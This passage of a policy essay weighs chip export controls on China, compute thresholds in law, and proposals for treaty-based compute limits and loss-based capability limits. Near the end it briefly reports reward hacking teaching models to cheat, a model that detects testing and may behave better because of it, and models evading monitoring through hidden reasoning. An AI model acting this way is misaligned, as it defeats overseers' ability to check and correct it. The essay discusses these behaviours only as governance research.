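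Huang's favourite precedent is 5G. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he says Huawei had a billion phone users in China to itself, grew large by serving them, and then exported its equipment to the countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. He expects the same to happen with AI if American companies stay out of the Chinese market.

#### What China does either way

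The usual reply is that China will pursue self-sufficiency whether or not it can buy American chips. Pottinger quotes Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said in January 2026 that imported Nvidia chips would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently. Wei added that the purpose of importing technology "is to catch up better". Chinese officials have since acted on this view by holding back most of the H200s that the United States was willing to license.

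This badly weakens the first premise. Private companies may want Nvidia's chips as much as Culpium suggests, but they can't become dependent on chips that their own government won't let them import.

The third premise has problems as well. Just Security, an American law and policy website, compares AI chips to generators rather than to utility companies, because the seller can't switch them off after the sale. A Chinese company with 10,000 H200s could go on using them for years if relations broke down. The United States would have some leverage because the company would still want Nvidia's next chips and software updates, but it could use that leverage only by refusing to sell them. The policy of dependence therefore needs a credible threat to cut off sales, and each use of that threat gives Chinese buyers a reason to find another supplier.

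The advocates also sometimes contradict themselves. Two months after Sacks defended the H20, Beijing told companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. Webull quotes Sacks as concluding that China "is not desperate for our chips". Huang says that China has all the chips it needs. If that is true, China doesn't depend on American chips now and has little reason to start.

Sales may still have some effect. American software attracted Chinese developers for years before the controls, and many still prefer it. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* observes that both sides of the debate want American AI to stay ahead and disagree mainly about how dependent China is willing to become. In late 2026, China appears unwilling to become very dependent, though that might have been different in 2021.

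### Does denial speed up substitutes?

A related argument can succeed even if the one about dependence fails. Chinese leaders may want self-sufficiency in any case, but a shortage could help them get it sooner:

1. When Chinese companies can't buy foreign chips, they buy domestic ones.
2. The extra money and experience make domestic chips better.
3. Once those chips are good enough, the United States can no longer use chips to slow China down.
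4. Therefore, denial wears out the very chokepoint it relies on.

In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), the engineering professor Rakesh Kumar argues that export controls only pushed China to build its own "AI machine". Experts in the Global Times article *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) agree, although the Chinese state-run newspaper has good reason to want American officials to believe this.

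Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones, high-speed rail and other industries without facing comparable American controls. These examples show that China doesn't need export controls to build an industry, but controls could still lead it to build one faster.

He argues more convincingly that China isn't succeeding at the leading edge of AI chips because the controls deny it "time, tools, know-how, and scale". A guaranteed market is of limited use to a chipmaker that can't get good lithography machines or enough memory. Domestic demand already exceeds what Huawei can supply, so another customer who can't buy from Nvidia probably adds little to Huawei's output this year. Such customers may matter more later, when the factories can expand production.

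Huang warned in December 2025 that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20% to 30%. Huawei now makes about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. At Huang's rates, taking 25% for the rest of the world, it would catch up in about seven years:

ln(1 / 0.038) / ln(2 / 1.25) ≈ 7

But Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's annual output of computing power will more than double each year between 2026 and 2028, rather than grow by 25%, so Huawei would never catch up if it grew at the same rate. Huang compares whole industries, and most of the chips they make have nothing to do with AI.

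There is also a case for making China pay for its own chip industry. Pottinger estimates that Beijing has put $145 billion into chips since 2014 and recently set aside nearly $70 billion more. He says China's leaders should be allowed to spend hundreds of billions "only to stay in second place" if they want to. That argument is reasonable only as long as China stays in second place.

### Better algorithms

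The objections so far concern China's supply of chips. Another concerns how many chips anyone needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A rule based on an amount of compute works only if that amount is a good guide to what a model can do.
2. Better data and training methods keep changing what developers can do with a given amount.
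3. Nobody has been good at predicting which abilities appear at which scale.
4. Therefore, a fixed limit on compute is likely to fail.

She criticizes the training thresholds in American and European law, not export controls, but the second premise is a problem for both. She gives examples of small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, released in 2023 with 180 billion.

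That example exaggerates the change. Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, and Meta trained Llama, the smaller model, on about four times as much text as Falcon. Falcon used roughly five times as much compute, not 22 times. A fivefold saving within about a year is still large. In image recognition, where measurements go back further, Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

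#### Two developers and one improvement

Pilz and colleagues reply that better algorithms help everyone, including whoever has the most compute. They distinguish an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", which lets each developer reach a higher level than before.

Suppose one developer can use 10^27 operations for a training run and another can use 10^26. A worrying ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations with today's methods. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute raises performance by 10 points, so returns diminish. Then someone publishes a method that makes training twice as efficient.

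| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations available | 10^27 | 10^26 |
| Performance before | 50 | 40 |
| Has the worrying ability before? | Yes | No |
| What the same operations are now worth | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Performance after | 53 | 43 |
| Has the worrying ability after? | Yes | Yes |

The larger developer is still 10 points ahead, as Pilz and colleagues would expect, but the smaller one has gained the ability, which worries Hooker. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on what the controls are for. Better algorithms do little harm to controls meant to maintain a lead over China, but they eventually defeat controls meant to keep a particular weapon out of Chinese hands.

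The same example shows how much time a lead in compute provides. The smaller developer reaches the larger one's old level once training has become ten times as efficient. In general, if one developer has *R* times the other's compute and efficiency doubles every *d* months:

lag in months = *d* × log₂ *R*

With *R* = 10 and *d* = 9, the lag is about 30 months. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the lag would be 15 months, even though the performance gap at any moment would still be 10 points. This weakens the safety argument, because the critical period gets shorter just when new abilities are arriving faster.

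The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much chip sales would shorten China's lag. If exports of the two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered reduced the American advantage in compute from sevenfold to fourfold, the lag would shrink by 9 × log₂(7/4), or about 7 months. That is probably too high, because the actual lag of Chinese models is only about a third of the 25 months that the formula predicts for a sevenfold advantage. If the effect of the sales is smaller in the same proportion, they would shorten the lag by about two months. It is debatable whether those two months are worth more to the United States than Nvidia's revenue, but the contest depends on much more than them.

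#### Where the reply fails

The example assumes that both developers learn of the new method at once. Leading companies now publish much less than they used to, so they may keep some improvements to themselves and widen the gap. Espionage, published weights and training on the outputs of a rival's model all narrow it. Ansari adds that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it, so a developer who gets hold of a good model needs far less compute than one who starts from scratch.

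A lead in performance also loses its value when extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A leader gains nothing by improving it. The same could be true of a dangerous ability. If 43 points are enough to design a weapon, somebody else's score of 53 offers little protection.

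Some dangerous models may need very little compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train. A single H200 running at peak speed could perform them in 28 hours. No chip control could prevent a determined state from building a specialised biological model on that scale, which is why Sastry and colleagues list such models among the limits of their own approach.

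A newer trend helps the case for chip controls. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could undermine rules based on training compute, since a model below the threshold might be made to perform as well as one above it. But the extra computation also needs chips, so a limit on the total number of chips in a country restricts both training and running models, provided it also covers the chips that the country's companies rent abroad.

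### Taiwan

Denying China chips may also affect the risk of war. Nearly all the best AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. If Chinese companies depend on TSMC, an invasion that destroyed its factories would hurt China as well as the United States. But if American rules cut those companies off, China has less to lose. It might gain from a blockade, since the United States would lose its main source of AI chips while China would still have Huawei's. ChinaTalk mentions China's continued dependence on TSMC as another argument for selling it chips.

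The argument that selling AI chips to China makes an attack on Taiwan less likely is reasonable, but it is hard to know how strong it is. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI, and its leaders would have to consider an American military response, sanctions and their own political survival. Access to a few hundred thousand H200s a year seems minor by comparison. Even without them, China would have a great deal to lose, because it still imports many ordinary chips from Taiwan that the controls don't cover. And if China did attack, the chips sold to keep the peace could strengthen its army.

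The worry grows if both governments come to believe that AI will settle their rivalry for good. A Chinese leader who believed this and saw the American lead growing every year would have a motive to act before it was too late. American officials who describe AI as a race with one winner make that belief more likely. Nobody has a good estimate of how far chip policy changes the probability of war, but a war over Taiwan would be so destructive that even a small change could outweigh the commercial arguments on both sides.

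### Who gains power from scarcity

Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but warn that it can concentrate power. Whoever decides who may have scarce chips gains influence over everyone who needs them. Export licensing gives that decision to a few officials in one country, who can use it for purposes unrelated to weapons. The American government has already bargained with some of its controls in trade talks. Large American cloud companies also benefit, because they can build data centres in places where their local competitors need a licence.

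One answer is that power over compute would be concentrated even without government controls. If the United States dropped every control, Nvidia would still decide which customers to serve first, and a handful of companies would still own most of the chips, whereas voters can at least replace a government. Regulators can also watch a few large developers more easily than many small ones, and Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing the large ones would deal with the most severe risks for a time.

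That answer works only if someone restrains the officials. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controlled technologies periodically, using compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs, and putting safeguards on how officials make decisions. American policy does fairly well on the first, since most consumer chips are exempt, but badly on the safeguards. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills before Congress, would help a little by making the Commerce Department notify and certify to Congress before it approves sensitive licences. But it would only check officials who want to allow sales, and wouldn't help a foreign company that they refuse.

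### Countries without chips

Small countries have a different complaint. They pose no threat to the United States, yet they depend on American decisions for a technology that their hospitals, banks and armed forces may soon need. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, which leaves about 10% for more than 190 other countries.

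This stopped being a theoretical worry in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to get licences for foreign users of its best models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government departments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

The obvious response is "sovereign compute", meaning AI hardware that a country controls itself. Its usefulness depends on the country's goals. Woodward and Rogoyski think nearly no one can keep pace with the leaders in training models, because the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that could just afford to train one today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to do so three years from now.

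Running someone else's model is far cheaper. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a copy stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 2,800 gigabytes. Twenty H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold one copy. At the price Nvidia reportedly offered Chinese buyers, the chips would cost about $540,000. That is a small sum even for a poor country's government, and nobody abroad could switch the model off. Serving a whole population would take many more copies, though.

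This kind of independence has limits. The country still has to buy the chips, and several of the most eager buyers now need American licences. The best models with published weights are Chinese, so a government that runs one may escape dependence on Washington but face political trouble over Beijing. The model will also be weaker than the leading closed ones, at least at finding and fixing security flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access to American models, domestic control over running and deploying AI, and computing capacity shared between neighbouring countries.

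Supporters of denial can fairly say that most of this inequality comes from money and industrial history. Kenya would not have a leading AI laboratory even if BIS had never written a rule about chips. But licensing adds a legal barrier to the economic one, and the countries that face it had no part in the decision. If the United States wants them to accept the controls, it would be sensible to offer reliable access in return.

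### How soon does powerful AI arrive?

Many of these arguments depend on when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between states. Denying China chips reduces its computing power now. If critics are right about substitutes, it also makes Chinese production grow faster, so China eventually has more computing power than it would have had otherwise.

Suppose that selling freely would give China twice as much computing power today as denial does, and that its total would then grow by 40% a year. If denial raises the growth rate to 60%, China's total under denial overtakes the other path after about five years:

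ln 2 / ln(1.60 / 1.40) ≈ 5.2 years

If denial raises the growth rate only to 45%, the crossing takes almost twenty years. These growth rates are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Someone who expects the decisive years before 2030 should favour denial even if it speeds up Chinese industry quite a lot, while someone who expects them in the 2040s should worry much more about what that industry will look like.

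Timelines also affect which hardware to restrict. A ban on chips works faster than a ban on chipmaking machines, so chips are the priority if timelines are short, and the machines are if timelines are long. Someone with long timelines could consistently support selling China H200s, to take customers from Huawei, while refusing it every lithography machine. That person could agree with Huang about chips and also with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial.

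Very short timelines weaken the case again. Chips ordered today may take many months to reach a working data centre, so if powerful AI were only months away, a decision about next year's exports would come too late. The safety argument would still matter, but would depend almost entirely on how American developers used their existing lead.

Other disagreements are factual too, including how fast Chinese memory and lithography improve and whether American developers would use extra time for safety. People who share aims can reach opposite conclusions because they answer these questions differently, and they should be able to change their minds as evidence comes in.

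### What evidence can't settle

Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Lewis lists higher Chinese economic output among the harms of selling H200s. That makes sense in terms of American rivalry with China, but higher output also means better medicine and higher incomes for 1.4 billion people, and someone who cares about them as much as about Americans would count it as a benefit. Such a person might still support denying China the chips for fear of war or surveillance, but it would take a greater danger to convince them.

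People also differ about whom to trust. Feith describes the contest as one between governments that restrain power and governments that concentrate it, which many Americans will find obvious. A European official whose department lost its AI tools in June might agree that Beijing would be worse and still not want Washington to control access. Estimates of China's chip production may not change that official's mind.

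## Could compute be limited by agreement instead of denial?

Export controls limit China's compute but let American developers use as much as they can buy. An agreement could limit compute in both countries. It would rely on the same properties of compute as export controls do, since inspectors can count chips no matter who owns them. But it would need the consent of every government it binds, including the United States.

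No such agreement exists, but some governments already impose duties on developers who train with a lot of compute, and that experience is a useful place to start.

### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

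Heim and Koessler argue for such rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They think compute is too crude to determine what a developer must do, but works well as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a threshold spares small developers from rules meant for large ones. Regulators can then apply better tests to the models that exceed it.

The filter may soon let through too many models. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed the EU figure by the end of 2028. The paper also considers a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 15 new models a year, which is much more manageable. But if a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations, a moving threshold stops covering new models trained at that scale once somebody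 completes a run above 10^27, even though the ability is no safer.

A fixed threshold can also miss leading models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. These models, some of which advanced the frontier, fall below both state thresholds. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 since June. Ansari cites an earlier recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26, which now looks like a bad idea.

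Developers can also avoid a threshold deliberately. In one scheme Ansari describes, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A regulator could count the teacher's compute towards the threshold, but would first have to know that the teacher existed.

### A worldwide limit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter system, called a "Compute Pause Button". A binding international agreement would prevent training runs above a set amount of compute in every country. The paper gives 10^25 operations as an example of an initial limit. A panel of experts would revise the limit, for instance when a new model matched the best older ones with less compute. A limit of 10^25 would be drastic, because leading developers probably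 passed it in 2023.

Under the proposal, manufacturers would give every advanced chip an identifier and enter it in an international register of each chip's owner, location and declared purpose. Inspectors would compare the register with factory logs, customs papers and data-centre records. They could make surprise visits to suspicious sites, as inspectors can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also set quotas for chip production.

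The authority would use "offline licensing" to stop a run. Each licence would allow a chip to perform a limited number of operations, after which the chip would shut down or slow drastically until its owner obtained another licence. The authority could impose a pause by refusing renewals. This would work even without an internet connection, since somebody could deliver the licence on a physical device.

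The budget would have to be small. If a developer has *N* chips and the limit on a run is *T* operations, each chip's budget must stay below *T*/*N*. For ten thousand H200s and a limit of 10^25:

10^25 / 10,000 = 10^21 operations per chip

An H200 running at peak speed would use this up in about 12 days. With a hundred thousand chips, the budget would last 28 hours. The authority would constantly be renewing licences for chips used mostly to answer customers' questions, and it couldn't tell from a simple count of operations which chips were training a model.

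Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a more precise method, in which a secure processor beside each chip attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation produced it. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add them up to find the total for the finished model. This would let the inspector distinguish one enormous run from many unrelated tasks, but it depends on hardware that nobody makes yet.

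### Chips and fissile material

The closest model for this proposal is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined. Most of them promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their compliance by keeping accounts of nuclear material, visiting sites, installing cameras and testing samples for traces of undeclared work. A compute treaty could similarly offer access to chips in return for inspections.

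But the nuclear treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. A compute treaty with a similar exception for today's leaders would look a lot like export controls. The missile agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better precedent for limits on everyone, because each side accepted limits on its own weapons.

Ansari recommends starting with national rules, then moving to agreements between two countries and finally to a treaty with many members. He compares this with nuclear governance, which he says began with Soviet-American agreements and later widened. But the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first Soviet-American limits on long-range missiles. Seeking a two-country agreement before a worldwide one still makes sense for AI, because the United States and China control most of the relevant computing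 power.

Chips are harder to control than fissile material in several ways. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so detectors can find them at a border, while chips give off no such signal. Manufacturers also make millions of AI chips a year for ordinary businesses. And a developer can copy a finished model, so a compute treaty has to work before the training run ends.

Inspection is easier for chips than for plutonium, at least for the largest training runs, because so many chips are needed. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, whereas a leading developer needs thousands of chips. The table shows how many H200s could complete a run in a little under four months at peak speed, and what share of the roughly 44 million H100 equivalents in use worldwide they would represent.

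| Size of hidden run | H200s needed | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 10^26 operations | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| 10^27 operations | 100,000 | 0.2% |

A register missing one chip in 500 could therefore still rule out a hidden run of 10^27 operations on that timescale. It couldn't rule out one of 10^26, and a limit of 10^25 would require almost perfect records. The register would also start without the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for these is 660,000 H100 equivalents, enough for six runs of 10^27 at once.

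### What inspectors could verify

Ansari rates twenty methods of governing AI hardware by how close they are to working and how well they suit different kinds of rule. National regulators can do a good deal with existing methods, such as examining cloud companies' billing records. A treaty between rivals would depend much more on methods that still need research. The table applies these ratings to the main claims that would need checking under a treaty.

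| Claim | What inspectors can use now | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre has the chips its owner reports | Site visits | A complete chip register |
| A country has no large undeclared data centres | Power records and infrared images | Reliable ways to tell AI from other computing |
| A training run stayed below the limit | The developer's own figures | Secure meters on the chips |
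| A model came from the declared run | Little that works at this scale | Proof of training |
| Chips will stop if their owner breaks the rules | Cloud companies' power to close accounts | Secure licensing or off-switches |

Proof of training works by checking small parts of a run. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks a few intervals, repeats the training on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that the results match the saved copies. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. But researchers haven't proved that current versions are secure against cheating, and no version yet works at the scale of a leading model. The method also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared.

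A developer might hide such a run by dividing it. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM's training run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations could have been disguised as 58 separate runs of 10^22. Training across distant sites is also becoming easier. Start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and the computers in one project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether this would work for a leading model. If it does, inspectors will have to look for many medium-sized sites as well as a few huge ones.

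Ansari argues that treaty hardware only has to reveal tampering, not prevent it. A government laboratory could alter a few chips with specialised equipment, but altering thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find the traces later. A back door added during design or manufacture is more dangerous because it would affect every chip. Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about this if an American company supplied the treaty's chips, and American officials would have the same worry about Huawei.

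An agreement would also have to settle who could switch the chips off, since few governments would let Washington alone disable their data centres. One proposal, still only a concept, would require approval from a majority of a chosen group of governments, or from all of them. If approval had to be unanimous, a member that broke the rules could veto its own punishment.

The necessary hardware is unlikely to be widespread before 2032. Governments could require it while chipmaking remains concentrated, which Ansari expects to be the case until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Those dates are rough judgements, but they leave little time to spare. An agreement reached in the next few years would have to rely mainly on visits to large declared data centres, so it could credibly limit only very large runs.

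### Does denial make an agreement easier?

Export controls could help prepare for an agreement in the short run. Chips sold under licence leave a record of the buyer and destination, and tracing them would teach officials skills they would need under a treaty. As long as a few allied countries make nearly all the best chips, they could also require secure meters in new ones. They could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

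But the controls have also put some chips outside any future count. Smuggled chips are probably the worst problem, because their owners have a strong reason to hide them. Huawei's chips should be easier to count, since they come from a few large factories. A treaty couldn't ignore them, though, because this year's output of about 880,000 H100 equivalents would be enough for eight training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

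Inspectors could visit those factories only with Beijing's consent. If China bought all its chips abroad, the sellers could make inspections a condition of sale, but they have less leverage as China makes more of its own chips. Ansari cites a game-theory model with a similar result, in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own industry and very loose ones let evasion continue.

Denial may be more useful to a treaty as something to bargain with than as a permanent policy. The bargain would be hard to accept for anyone in Washington who wants the largest possible lead, because a limit on the largest training runs would restrict American developers first. Chinese leaders might welcome that. They would be much less likely to accept a treaty that left China's developers permanently behind, and continued denial makes it easier for them to suspect that this is the aim.

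### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have announced no limits on compute. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

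Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. Such an agreement would be very difficult to verify anyway, because counting chips doesn't show who approved a military strike.

The incident channel may be more useful for controlling compute. Officials who suspected a secret training run could at least raise it there before accusing the other side in public, although this would be a much weaker check than inspections.

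### Limiting capability instead

Some American developers would prefer to limit what models can do. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for AI companies based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

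A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln *p* over a large text

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better. "Pretraining loss" is measured after the model has learned from a large body of text but before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers and successful work.

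This measure tracks ability more directly than compute does. If a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of chips, the loss should fall, but a compute threshold wouldn't reflect the improvement. However, the proposal lacks most of what a working agreement needs. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

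Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general ability:

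| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily manipulate the measure. For example, a developer could change how it ends pretraining to make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. This would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A common limit would also need a common test, because each company currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

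The remaining drawback concerns safety. If companies could improve their models only through reinforcement learning, they would do more of it, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence because the largest model also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better for that reason.

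OpenAI has a reasonable answer to some of this. It wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and it has found that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. If the main worry is hidden reasoning, pretraining loss may be a good warning sign even though it is a poor measure of general ability. Kaplan accepts that the risk exists but expects monitoring models to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

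All these tests need access to the model, which a company may grant to an outside evaluator more readily than a government will grant it to a rival. Chips are easier to check from outside. An agreement could therefore use compute to decide which developers need close examination, then use capability tests to decide what those developers may do next. Heim and Koessler suggest a similar approach for national laws.

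An agreement would probably have to limit a developer's total compute instead of the compute in each training run. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much. A company could therefore keep every run below the limit and still need a very large number of chips.
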